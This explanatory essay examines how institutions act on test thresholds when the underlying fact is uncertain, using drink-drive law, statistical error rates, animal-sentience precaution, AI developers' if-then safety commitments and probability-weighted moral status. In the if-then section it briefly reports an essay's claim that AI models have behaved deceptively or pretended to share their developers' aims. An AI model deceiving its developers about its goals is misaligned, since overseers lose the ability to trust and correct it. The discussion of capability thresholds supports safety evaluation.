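# Behavioral Tests as Institutional Decision Rules: Acting on a Threshold When the Underlying Fact Is Unsettled

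## Testing to learn a fact and testing to decide an action

Institutions often have to decide how to treat a person, an animal or a machine when the decision depends on an *underlying fact* that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a crab feels pain. A hospital must decide whether a confused patient may refuse surgery. A government must decide whether its cruelty laws should cover crabs. An artificial intelligence (AI) company must decide whether a new model could help someone build a weapon and so needs tighter safeguards. These institutions can observe behavior, such as what the patient says about the operation, how a crab reacts to an injury, or which tasks the model completes.

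Many institutions deal with this by adopting a *decision rule*, which sets in advance which action follows each test result. The *threshold* is the result at which the rule requires action. The people who write such rules often admit that reaching the threshold does not prove the underlying fact. Statisticians, philosophers, lawyers and scientists disagree about whether it is right to act on the result anyway. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between using a test to learn whether something is true and using it to decide what to do next. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same test can serve both.

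### The drink-drive limit

Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* uses both kinds of test, in consecutive sections. Section 4 makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink or drugs, meaning that the driver's ability to drive properly is impaired at the time. To convict, a court has to decide whether this driver was impaired on this journey, from evidence such as how the car moved and what a doctor found afterwards. Section 5 creates a separate offence of driving with more alcohol in the body than the prescribed limit, which the Act put at 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath or 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. This offence doesn't require impairment, so an experienced drinker who drives home flawlessly at 85 milligrams is guilty of it, but a novice who is dangerously unsteady at 60 is not, although prosecutors can still charge the novice under section 4.

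In Scotland the blood limit is 50 milligrams, so a driver at 60 commits the section 5 offence there but not in England, although no one thinks alcohol works differently in the two countries. In January 2026 the UK government announced a plan to lower the limit in England and Wales to the Scottish figure (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit*, 2026). In late November ministers were still preparing their response to the consultations (Road Safety GB, *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*). They can make the change without any new discovery about impairment if they decide that preventing more deaths is worth convicting more people who might have driven home safely.

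### Rules of behavior and their two errors

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave this second use of a test its mathematical form in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), which begins with a puzzle about stars. Astronomers see stars close together in the sky and wonder whether the stars form a physical system or only happen to line up. They can calculate the probability that so tight a grouping would occur by chance, and conclude that the stars form a system if that probability is tiny. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought no test of this kind could be reliable, but Émile Borel, another mathematician, thought one could be, provided the astronomer chose the right feature of the stars to measure.

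Neyman and Pearson sided with Bertrand as long as the aim was to find out about that particular group of stars. No calculation of probability, they held, could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They then changed the aim. Without hoping to know whether each hypothesis is true, a researcher can look for "rules to govern our behaviour" that will not lead to error too often in the long run. Their example of such a rule is short. Take a hypothesis H, calculate some number x from the observations, and compare it with a value x₀ chosen beforehand:

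- if x > x₀, reject H;
- if x ≤ x₀, accept H.

A statistician can often prove how the rule will perform over many cases, for instance that anyone who follows it will reject H in no more than 1% of the cases where it is true. But following the rule doesn't show whether H is true in the case at hand.

In the problems that institutions face, H is usually the claim that the underlying fact is absent, and rejecting H means taking action. The rule can then go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* occurs when the rule triggers action although the underlying fact is absent. A *false negative* occurs when the rule triggers no action although the underlying fact is present. Their rates are conditional probabilities:

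- false positive rate α = P(action | fact absent)
- false negative rate β = P(no action | fact present)

Raising x₀ lowers α and generally raises β. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that a researcher can easily make α as small as they like by rejecting H less often. It is harder to do this without missing too many cases in which H is false, so their method is to choose the test with the smallest β at a given α.

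They declined to use mathematics to decide how to balance the two risks. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and current ethical views about punishment. Statistical theory can show how to control the two risks, and the investigator has to decide how much of each to bear.

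α is the share of cases without the underlying fact in which the rule triggers action. Readers new to these rates often confuse it with the chance that a given action was a mistake, which can be much higher. Suppose an institution applies a rule with an α of 1 percent and a β of 20 percent to 10,000 cases, and the fact is present in 100 of them. The rule triggers action in 80 of those 100 cases and in 99 of the 9,900 where the fact is absent. So 99 of the 179 actions, more than half, are false positives.

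A false positive is different from a faulty measurement. The flawless driver at 85 milligrams is a false positive with respect to impairment, even though the laboratory measured the blood and the court applied section 5 correctly. If a machine reads 85 when the true figure is 70, the measurement is faulty. A separate rule guards against such errors by counting only the lower of two breath specimens given at the police station.

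### "Inductive behavior" and Fisher's objection

Neyman went on to claim that scientists, too, follow rules of behavior, whether they notice it or not. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) divided the last phase of any study into three steps. Researchers imagine several hypotheses, deduce what each would lead them to observe, and decide to act in a certain way. Most philosophers called the whole phase "inductive reasoning". Neyman thought the last step was "an act of will" rather than reasoning, and proposed the name *inductive behavior* for the practice of adjusting one's actions to the results of observation.

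Neyman's main example came from a textbook by Ronald Fisher, the most influential statistician of the period. Fisher had analyzed crosses between mice, found that the observed proportions would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and written that the departures from expectation were "not fortuitous". Neyman replied that this does not follow, because chance alone would still produce such a result about once in a hundred experiments. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk by choosing to proceed as though the departures were real, perhaps until new experiments were done.

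Neyman also disliked Fisher's automatic use of the same 0.01 cut-off everywhere. If wrongly rejecting a hypothesis would have grave consequences, 0.001 may be better. In other cases, a test at 0.01 will detect an important effect less than half the time, while a cut-off of 0.02 or 0.05 might raise the chance of detection to 0.8. When a study has little power to detect an important effect, Neyman thought researchers should report that it was too small to support a definite attitude either way.

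On this account, actions depend on consequences as well as beliefs. Neyman gave the example of a pleasure trip by airplane. He was firmly convinced that the flight would not end in an accident, but he bought accident insurance anyway. His public health example was the Salk polio vaccine. A health authority could vaccinate all children under sixteen, only those from six to sixteen, or nobody, and it needs a way to choose among these options using the trial data.

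In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) attacked treating significance tests in scientific research as a kind of acceptance procedure, which is a factory's rule for passing or refusing a batch of goods. In the stock example, which Birnbaum (1977) traces to Neyman and Pearson, a lamp manufacturer tests a sample of lamps to decide whether to put the batch on the market. Fisher listed "inductive behavior" among three phrases that he said had misled mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. The others were "repeated sampling from the same population" and errors of the "second kind" (false negatives).

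The statistician George Box, in *Quality Improvement*, describes Fisher as an interested participant in industrial meetings who noted how sampling inspection helped keep out bad products. Fisher did not object to this use in industry, but he denied that rules for balancing a producer's risk against a consumer's could be the basis for a theory of scientific inference. His objection has force because a manufacturer can put a price on a bad batch, whereas a scientific conclusion stays open to revision and is used by people with many different purposes, so no single set of losses applies to it.

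Neyman (1956) answered that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires considering the alternatives to a hypothesis and the probabilities of both types of error. Fisher had blamed Neyman for recasting Fisher's tests as commercial technology, but Pearson (1955) wrote in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* that the original heresy had been his own. Pearson was also less strict than Neyman about the principle, and saw no reason to suppose that there is one best way to connect mathematical theory with ordinary rational thought.

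An institution that has to act can accept almost all of Fisher's argument, including that passing a threshold is not a scientific finding, since it never claimed otherwise. But it doesn't have a scientist's freedom to wait. While a government postpones its decision about crabs, they remain without legal protection, and fishmongers will go on boiling them alive.

Fisher's complaint about repeated sampling is harder to answer. A long-run error rate is defined over a long series of decisions. Police forces breathalyze many drivers, so it makes sense to ask how often someone who was fit to drive is over the limit. But a legislature may decide about crabs once in a generation, and it is unclear which series that decision belongs to. The lamp manufacturer's customers also find out eventually which lamps were bad, whereas nobody finds out later whether the crab was in pain. The guarantee that Neyman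 and Pearson offered is therefore real for some institutions and closer to an analogy for others.

### Acceptance, presumption and fiction

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1992) distinguishes two attitudes that people conflate in ordinary speech. Belief is an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty. *Acceptance* is voluntary and all-or-nothing. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for a given purpose, whether or not one believes it. On this distinction, officials can act as though a claim were true while doubting it, without being dishonest or confused. One of Cohen's test cases is a jury, whose members might use their verdict to declare either what they believe or what they accept. A juror who has read damning gossip about the defendant may feel sure of his guilt and still vote to acquit, because the evidence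 given in court does not establish it.

Accepting a claim, unlike believing it, also commits a person to whatever they can see follows from it. Suppose an official thinks it 40 percent likely that crabs feel pain, but accepts that they do for the purposes of a regulation on slaughter. Within that regulation, the official must also accept that boiling a live crab may hurt it, even though their private estimate is still 40 percent. Institutions use a threshold to move from belief to acceptance, because evidence comes in degrees and a regulation either applies or does not.

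Courts have two older devices that serve a similar purpose. A *legal presumption* requires a court to accept one fact once a party has proved another, usually unless the other side disproves the presumed fact. A *legal fiction* requires a court to treat something as true even when everyone knows it is false.

Early American drink-driving law treated a blood alcohol reading as important evidence of impairment. A 1938 model act, described in Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness*, divided drivers into three bands. At 0.05 percent blood alcohol or less, a driver did not count as under the influence. Between 0.05 and 0.15 percent, the reading mattered only together with other evidence. At 0.15 percent and above, the court presumed that the driver was under the influence. Indiana adopted the scheme in 1939, and other states followed with similar limits, according to Minnesota House Research Department's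 *The History of 0.08 Percent Alcohol Concentration* (2003). Drivers could rebut the presumption with contrary evidence. Later "illegal per se" laws made driving at a given concentration a crime in itself.

Britain still uses a presumption for a narrower point, the driver's alcohol level at the time of driving. Police take the specimen some time afterward, and a court must assume that the driver had at least as much alcohol in the body while driving, unless the driver proves that later drinking explains the excess. Thomas Goldsmith's breath specimen read 71, about twice the limit. The police calculated that his level while driving had been 46, and his own expert put it at no more than 57, according to the Law Gazette's *Assumptions*. The High Court held in 2009 that the assumption applied only to trials, according to LCCSA's *Thomas Neil Goldsmith v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009),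 a solicitors' association's note on the case. The reading would have settled Goldsmith's guilt at a trial, but once he had pleaded guilty, the court could and should determine his actual level for sentencing, using the reading only as evidence.

Section 4 of the *Road Traffic Act* contains something close to a fiction. Under that section, it is an offence to be in charge of a car while unfit to drive. A drunk man asleep in his parked car with the keys in his pocket is, on any ordinary view, in charge of it. But if he proves that there was no likelihood of his driving until he was fit again, the court must deem him not to have been in charge.

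Under Section 5, the court does not have to decide whether the driver at 85 milligrams was impaired, so it needs neither a presumption nor a fiction that he was. This avoids an argument about impairment, but it also takes away the driver's chance to show that he was not impaired, which a presumption would leave him. A fiction carries a different risk, that people outside the courtroom will mistake it for a finding of fact.

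### Three cases and four views

Three cases illustrate these distinctions where the underlying fact is much harder to determine than impairment. The first is the functional test of *mental capacity*, a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, an assessor considers whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. If the person cannot, someone else may make the decision for them.

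The second case is animal law. Some governments decide which animals to protect by considering whether they have *sentience*, the capacity for feelings such as pain or pleasure. Scientists check a group of animals against a list of *indicators*, which are traits or behaviors, such as tending a wound, that make sentience more likely but don't prove it.

The third case comes from the safety policies of AI developers. A *capability threshold* in such a policy is a level of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Evaluators give the model tasks in a laboratory, but they want to know how much it would help a determined person do serious harm outside the laboratory.

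Views on what institutions should do in such cases fall into four groups. The first wants the institution to set a threshold in advance, based on how serious each kind of error would be, and to act when the evidence crosses it. The second would weigh probabilities instead, because a threshold can lead to opposite treatment of two cases with almost the same evidence. The third rejects acting on behavior while the underlying fact is still in doubt, but its members disagree about what settles the fact. Some require proof beyond behavior, while others hold that the right behavior is enough. The fourth would fix legal standing without any test, so that an adult keeps the right to make her own decisions however she performs in an assessment.

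## The case for acting on a threshold before the fact is known

People who favor thresholds point out that an institution affects others whether or not it acts, and that if nobody can observe the underlying fact, proof may never come. A lack of proof is therefore not enough reason to leave things as they are. The institution should instead decide how much evidence is enough, based on the harm a wrong decision would do, and commit to that threshold before the next result comes in.

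### How the costs of error set the bar

Let F be the loss from a false positive and M the loss from a false negative (a missed case). Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the correct decision, so a correct decision has zero loss.

| | Fact present | Fact absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F |
| Do not act | M | 0 |

If the fact has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM. An institution that wants to keep the expected cost down should act when

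pM ≥ (1 − p)F,

which is the same as

p ≥ F / (F + M).

When the two errors are equally bad, the bar is 50 percent. When missing a case is 19 times as bad as acting needlessly, F is 1 and M is 19, so the bar is 1/20, or 5 percent. An official who thinks crabs probably feel nothing can therefore have good reason to protect them. The formula can also set the bar above 50 percent. Most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, so a criminal court should convict only when it is nearly sure.

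The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) applies the same method to a decision about skating. A man thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold him as not, an 80 percent chance, and he would enjoy skating as much as he would dislike a soaking. He should try the ice, because 80 percent is above the 50 percent threshold for acting. If a soaking were ten times as bad as skating is good, the threshold would rise to about 91 percent and he should stay on the shore, even though his estimate of the ice hasn't changed.

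Institutions usually set their thresholds on test results, so they need to know which results take the probability past the bar. That depends on the *likelihood ratio* of a result, which is how many times more often the result occurs when the fact is present than when it is absent:

L = P(result | fact present) / P(result | fact absent)

A ratio above 1 counts in favor of the fact and a ratio below 1 counts against it. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on the fact after the test equal L times the odds before it. A probability of F/(F + M) is the same as odds of F to M, so an institution that gave the fact a probability of p₀ before the test should act when

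L ≥ (F/M) × (1 − p₀)/p₀.

With the same costs as before and a p₀ of 10 percent, the odds against the fact are 9 to 1 and the required ratio is 9/19, or about 0.47. Because this is below 1, the institution should act even on a result that is mild evidence against the fact. Suppose that animals that feel pain fail a certain test 40 percent of the time, and animals that feel none fail it 80 percent of the time. A failure then has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability of pain from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, which is still above the 5 percent threshold. An institution with only this test would not need to run it, because it would act whether the animals passed or failed. With a better test, with failure rates of 20 and 90 percent, a failure would lower the probability to about 2.4 percent, and the institution should not act.

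A rule can be wrong in most of the cases where it triggers action and still be much better than having no rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 99 of the institution's 179 actions were false positives, and it missed 20 cases. With a loss of 1 for each false positive and 19 for each miss, those errors add up to 99 + 380 = 479. Never acting would have produced a loss of 1,900, and acting every time would have produced a loss of 9,900.

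These results depend on the assumed numbers. If missing a case were four times as bad as acting needlessly, the institution should act once the probability reached 20 percent. Starting from a prior of 10 percent, it would need evidence favoring the fact with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25. Nobody has measured M for crabs, or the probability that they feel pain. In such cases, the formula is better for judging whether the required probability should rise or fall than for setting its exact value.

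### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Neyman had told statisticians to choose a stricter cut-off where a wrong rejection would have grave consequences. The philosopher Richard Rudner extended the point to all of science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He reasoned that no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. We would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb.

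Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term they owe to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the same premises. The same evidence might justify giving a batch of polio vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. A scientist who declares the batch free of live virus cannot serve both the veterinarian and the pediatrician. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each can apply it to their own decision. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting and rejecting to others.

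Rudner had already argued against this move. He said that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and so still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and granted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

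Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxins cause cancer to show that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that became central to American regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. Classing every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, at some risk to public health, while classing them all as malignant makes it look more dangerous, at a cost to industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the livers of rats on the higher doses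 showed visible signs of poisoning.

The pathologists could have reported the doubtful growths as doubtful, as a follower of Jeffrey might recommend, and this would help with a few dozen slides. But researchers make many such choices, including which significance level to use and which data to discard. A regulator who receives a single final probability cannot remake them all. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

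For an institution, this dispute is mainly about who should make the judgment. If Jeffrey is right, and scientists give a legislature only a probability that crabs feel pain, the legislature must still decide whether that probability is high enough to justify a law. It can't do that sensibly without comparing how bad each of the two errors would be. Jeffrey also allowed that a scientist could instead judge separately for each use whether a hypothesis is acceptable. This is close to acceptance in Cohen's sense, which is always for a given purpose.

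### Birch's rule for animal law

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a rule of this kind for legislatures in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). He adapted it from the United Nations' 1992 principle on the environment, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Under Birch's *Animal Sentience Precautionary Principle*, when animals face seriously bad outcomes for their welfare, uncertainty about whether they are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect them. He thinks the outcomes are serious enough because of the numbers involved, with fisheries catching between one and three trillion wild fish a year.

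The principle does not specify how much evidence a legislature needs. For this, Birch borrows from the philosopher Stephen John, who reads precautionary principles as a pair of rules, one about evidence and one about action. Under the first, policymakers should set a deliberately low bar for accepting, for the purposes of policy, a live scientific hypothesis that links human activity to a seriously bad outcome. For example, regulators should want some evidence that neonicotinoid pesticides cause bee colonies to collapse before restricting them, but should not wait until the question is settled. Under the second, once the evidence clears the bar, policymakers should move directly to finding the most cost-effective way to prevent the outcome, without reopening the question of whether it is worth preventing.

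Birch calls his own rule about evidence BAR. For the purpose of making animal protection law, there is enough evidence that an order of animals is sentient if two conditions hold:

- at least one species in the order shows at least one credible indicator of sentience;
- the evidence for this is statistically significant and comes from experiments that meet normal scientific standards.

His rule about action, ACT, is that lawmakers should aim to bring all such animals under animal protection law. It doesn't specify what the law should require for each kind of animal.

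Birch considers motivational trade-offs one credible indicator. In these, an animal behaves as if weighing an injury against something else it wants. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs' responses depended on both the strength of the shock and the quality of the shell. Under BAR, this work is enough to protect all decapods, an order of about 15,000 species that includes crabs and lobsters. Birch left the full list of indicators to researchers, and a British review that he later led used eight criteria.

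Opponents often object that precaution lowers scientific standards. *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* sets out to answer three complaints, including "epistemic anarchy". Under BAR, the experiments must be as rigorous as any others. Birch relaxes the standard only afterward, by letting lawmakers infer sentience from a single indicator and extend the result from one species to its whole order.

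Birch's reasons for working with orders are practical. Researchers have studied only a handful of decapod species, so a legislature that required evidence for each one would leave nearly all of them unprotected indefinitely. Extending a result to a whole class would go too far, because crabs and krill share a class, but an experiment on crabs is weak evidence about krill. With orders, researchers can study one model species in each. Some species will probably gain protection they don't need, which a legislature should tolerate if failing to protect a species that needs it is much worse than protecting one that doesn't. Two commentators objected that modern biologists regard orders as artificial groupings. Birch agreed in his reply, *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), but kept the order as his unit because it is broad, familiar and fairly unambiguous.

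Other commentators wanted at least two indicators, and Europe's recent history gives them some support. In 2005 a European scientific panel recommended that the law on animal experiments should cover decapods, mainly because morphine seemed to dull crabs' defensive responses. In 2011 Elwood and Stuart Barr found no such effect in another species of crab, and suggested that the drug might only have left the crabs in the earlier research unable to move. A legislature that had followed BAR in 2005 would have acted on evidence that later looked doubtful. But Birch concludes that governments that treat every weakness in the evidence as a reason to drop the subject may not return to it for decades. By the time the morphine result came into question, researchers had better evidence from trade-offs, and neither the European Union nor Britain had responded to it when he wrote.

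Birch gave some ground in the revised ACT, which lets a government with evidence of only one indicator fund urgent research and promise an early review instead of protecting the animals at once. If the research finds nothing significant either way, the presumption favors protection. This changes the burden of proof, because people who want protection must first produce an indicator, but once they have, their opponents lose unless new evidence appears. He rejected the more radical idea of presuming that all animals are sentient until someone proves otherwise, because no one knows what would count as proof that a nematode worm feels nothing.

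The British bioscience industry had opposed including decapods in the European law, and its arguments can be restated in terms of M and F. It claimed that regulation would create paperwork without helping any animals. If so, M would be close to zero, since M counts only the harm that acting would prevent, and hardly any evidence could justify the law. The industry also warned that research would move abroad and that scientists would lose a reason to experiment on crabs instead of fish. Both warnings were claims that F is large. Birch replied that the complaint about paperwork would apply equally to regulating experiments on mammals. He took the other worries seriously, but as reasons to give invertebrates a lighter procedure, which would lower F while still covering them.

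The economist Yew-Kwang Ng makes the link to the formula explicit in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (2017). He argues that treating a sentient animal as if it felt nothing is far worse than the reverse mistake, so we should start protecting animals at a very low probability of sentience. Birch is sympathetic, and thinks BAR can serve as a rule of thumb for judging when an animal has reached that probability. In a separate paper on animal welfare science, Birch (2017) also bases burdens of proof on expected welfare, but he doesn't want lawmakers to have to do the calculation. They would have to measure the suffering of crabs and the jobs of food workers on a common scale, and could argue about it indefinitely. BAR gives them what he calls a "shortcut", but its disadvantage is that nobody can say which probability of sentience it corresponds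 to.

### Why fix the rule in advance

A legislature could accept everything so far and still prefer to leave each case to an expert committee. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) describes a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court or official settles afterward, when applying it. Britain's limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol is a rule in this sense, and its ban on driving while "unfit" is a standard.

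Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because someone has to investigate the question thoroughly at the start. But everyone who has to comply with a standard or enforce it must investigate again, so a rule takes less work overall when the same question comes up often. A rule is also easier to obey. A lobster wholesaler can check whether lobsters are on a list of protected animals before buying tanks, but can only guess how an inspector will interpret a duty toward "animals capable of suffering". Kaplow's point about frequency can favor a rule like BAR even though a parliament may discuss crabs only once in a generation, because BAR covers every order of animals, and there are more than 40 orders of bony fish alone.

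A rule will give the wrong answer in some cases, such as when a driver is over the limit but drives perfectly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer saw this as part of having a rule. If officials could set a rule aside whenever it seemed to conflict with its purpose, they would be following their own judgment of that purpose, and the rule would not constrain them.

Deciding case by case is also slow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces much of the support for precaution to cases in which governments ignored early warnings and avoidable damage followed. Without an agreed threshold, each new study starts another argument about how much evidence is enough, and people who profit from the delay have a reason to prolong it.

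The 2005 panel wrote that the evidence "clearly indicates" that decapods can feel pain, which Birch thinks was more than the evidence then supported. The bioscience industry answered that "extensive studies" had found nothing, though few scientists had looked. Birch thinks experts with different interests will naturally read thin evidence differently and distrust each other, and he doesn't accuse either side of dishonesty. He wants a standard they can all accept beforehand. He therefore excludes anecdotes from BAR, even those from reliable observers, because the other side will always question the witness. He also wants BAR to follow if scientists decide to require a significance level of 0.005, even though this would hurt his own case. Elwood's crab experiments would then fall short, and someone would have to repeat them with larger samples.

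Such a standard is easier to agree on early. A fishing company is more likely to accept a fair threshold while it doesn't know which of its catches will meet it. Once it knows, it has a reason to want a higher threshold.

### If-then commitments for AI

AI developers face the same temptation with much more money at stake. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes *if-then commitments*, an idea he helped develop in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay releasing or developing the model if those protections are not ready.

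In his main example, the capability is coaching a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that the threshold might be a chance of success above 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in a form that even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

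People can agree to such a commitment while disagreeing about how close the danger is. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the protections then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the developer to pay for little more than some tests. Engineers can also use the commitment to plan what to build and roughly when they will need it, which matters because strong security takes a long time to put in place.

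Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they mostly give models easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be capable of coaching a weapon-maker, but doing well doesn't show that a model is capable of it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that protections become mandatory when test results suggest a model is close to having the capability, before anyone has shown that it does. The cost formula supports this, since a false positive means unneeded security and perhaps a delayed product, whereas a false negative could mean a great many deaths. Karnofsky doubts that evaluators will ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails a test might pass it with better prompting or more tools.

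OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies along these lines by September 2024, and have revised them since. An online essay, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, shows what happens when nobody makes such a promise in time. It describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have since done all of these things or come close. No company had promised in 2020 to stop at those points, so none broke a promise by carrying on.

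Making the promise early doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also thinks early commitments can include an escape clause that would release a developer if a rival that ignores such limits were close to building a more capable model. This may be realistic, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is most intense. He wants regulators to enforce these commitments eventually, but in 2024 he thought it was probably too early to require them, because companies were still learning which tests and protections were practical.

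## The case for weighing probabilities instead of drawing a line

Under a single if-then commitment, a developer must provide the same protections for a model that barely reaches the threshold as for one far beyond it, but need not add any for a model that falls just short. Some philosophers think institutions should drop the cut-off and instead estimate how probable the underlying fact is, take modest precautions when the probability is low, and add more as it rises.

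### What a cut-off throws away

A government might protect animals once the probability that they are sentient reaches 5 percent, the threshold the cost formula gives when failing to protect a sentient animal is 19 times as bad as protecting one needlessly. If its scientists estimate 4 percent for limpets, 6 percent for shrimps and 90 percent for octopuses, it will fully protect shrimps but not protect limpets at all, although the evidence about them is almost the same. It will also give shrimps the same protection as octopuses, despite far stronger evidence that octopuses are sentient.

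The unequal treatment of limpets and shrimps does less damage than one might expect. At exactly 5 percent, acting and not acting have the same expected cost, and close to 5 percent the worse choice is only slightly worse. More is lost by having a single response for every animal above the line. Suppose that each group would suffer 1,000 units of harm if its members were sentient and nobody protected them, and that full protection consists of three measures:

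- rules on handling, which cost 5 and would prevent 500 units of harm;
- stunning before slaughter, which costs 12 and would prevent 400;
- a ban on live sale, which costs 33 and would prevent the last 100.

The whole package costs 50, which is 5 percent of the 1,000 in harm it would prevent, so a government that must take all of it or none should act if the probability of sentience is at least 5 percent. If the measures can be taken separately, each is worth taking when the probability of sentience times the harm the measure would prevent is at least its cost. That threshold is 1 percent for the handling rules, 3 percent for stunning and 33 percent for the ban. The table adds the cost of the measures taken to the expected harm that remains.

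| | Probability of sentience | All or nothing at 5% | Each measure judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limpets | 4% | Nothing: 40 | Handling and stunning: 17 + 4 = 21 |
| Shrimps | 6% | Everything: 50 | Handling and stunning: 17 + 6 = 23 |
| Octopuses | 90% | Everything: 50 | Everything: 50 |

The graded policy roughly halves the loss for limpets and shrimps and changes nothing for octopuses. It works because the cheap measures prevent most of the harm. If only a ban did any good, grading the response would not help. The graded policy also has three thresholds instead of one. A government can avoid thresholds only if it can vary its response smoothly, as it can with a research budget.

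The same loss occurs when a law imposes one penalty on acts that do different amounts of harm. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates this with pollution. Suppose that one pollutant does 2 units of harm per ton and another does 10, and the law charges 6 per ton for either. The charge deters a factory that would gain 4 by releasing a ton of the milder pollutant, even though the gain exceeds the harm. It also fails to deter a factory that would gain 8 by releasing a ton of the more harmful one, which does 10 units of harm.

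A cut-off also hides information from others who could use it. A supermarket might want to stop selling any animal that is more likely than not to feel pain. If the government publishes only a list of protected animals, the supermarket can't tell from the list whether shrimps meet that standard. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities for much the same reason.

### Three principles for uncertain minds

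In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Sebo compared three ways to treat a being that may or may not be sentient. An *incautionary principle* permits us to treat it as non-sentient. A *precautionary principle* requires us to treat it as sentient. An *expected value principle* requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

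Suppose a crab has a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and its interests, if it has any, matter half as much as a dog's. Under the incautionary principle, we can ignore the crab. Under the precautionary principle, we count it as half a dog, and under the expected value principle, as one-twentieth of a dog. If new research raises the probability to 20 percent, only the expected value figure changes.

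Sebo found the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He concluded that under either of the first two, we should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. Morality is then more demanding than we might have thought, and we are more often clueless about what to do.

The case against the incautionary principle is about risk. Someone who gives 90 percent probability to a theory on which plants feel nothing and 10 percent to one on which they do feel shouldn't act as though the second theory had no chance of being true. But Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, also grants that including too many beings can do harm, because we may sacrifice the interests of beings that can feel to those of things that can't. He proposes considering every being with a "non-negligible" chance of mattering and, other things being equal, giving priority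 to those more likely to matter.

### A threshold on probability

Sebo later developed this proposal with Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness. We already think that a small risk of killing someone counts against driving drunk, even when the driver will probably get home safely. Similarly, if a being has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, there is a non-negligible chance that we can harm it, so we should at least ask whether our actions would. Sebo and Long set the bar at one in a thousand. They think the right figure is lower, but they chose a higher one so that skeptics could not accuse them of making the argument too easy. They concluded that by 2030 some AI systems will have more than a one in a thousand chance of being conscious.

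This brings back a threshold, now on the probability itself, but falling below it matters much less if the interests of beings above it are weighted by their probability. A being at 0.09 percent loses less than a thousandth of full consideration, whereas the limpets at 4 percent lost all their protection.

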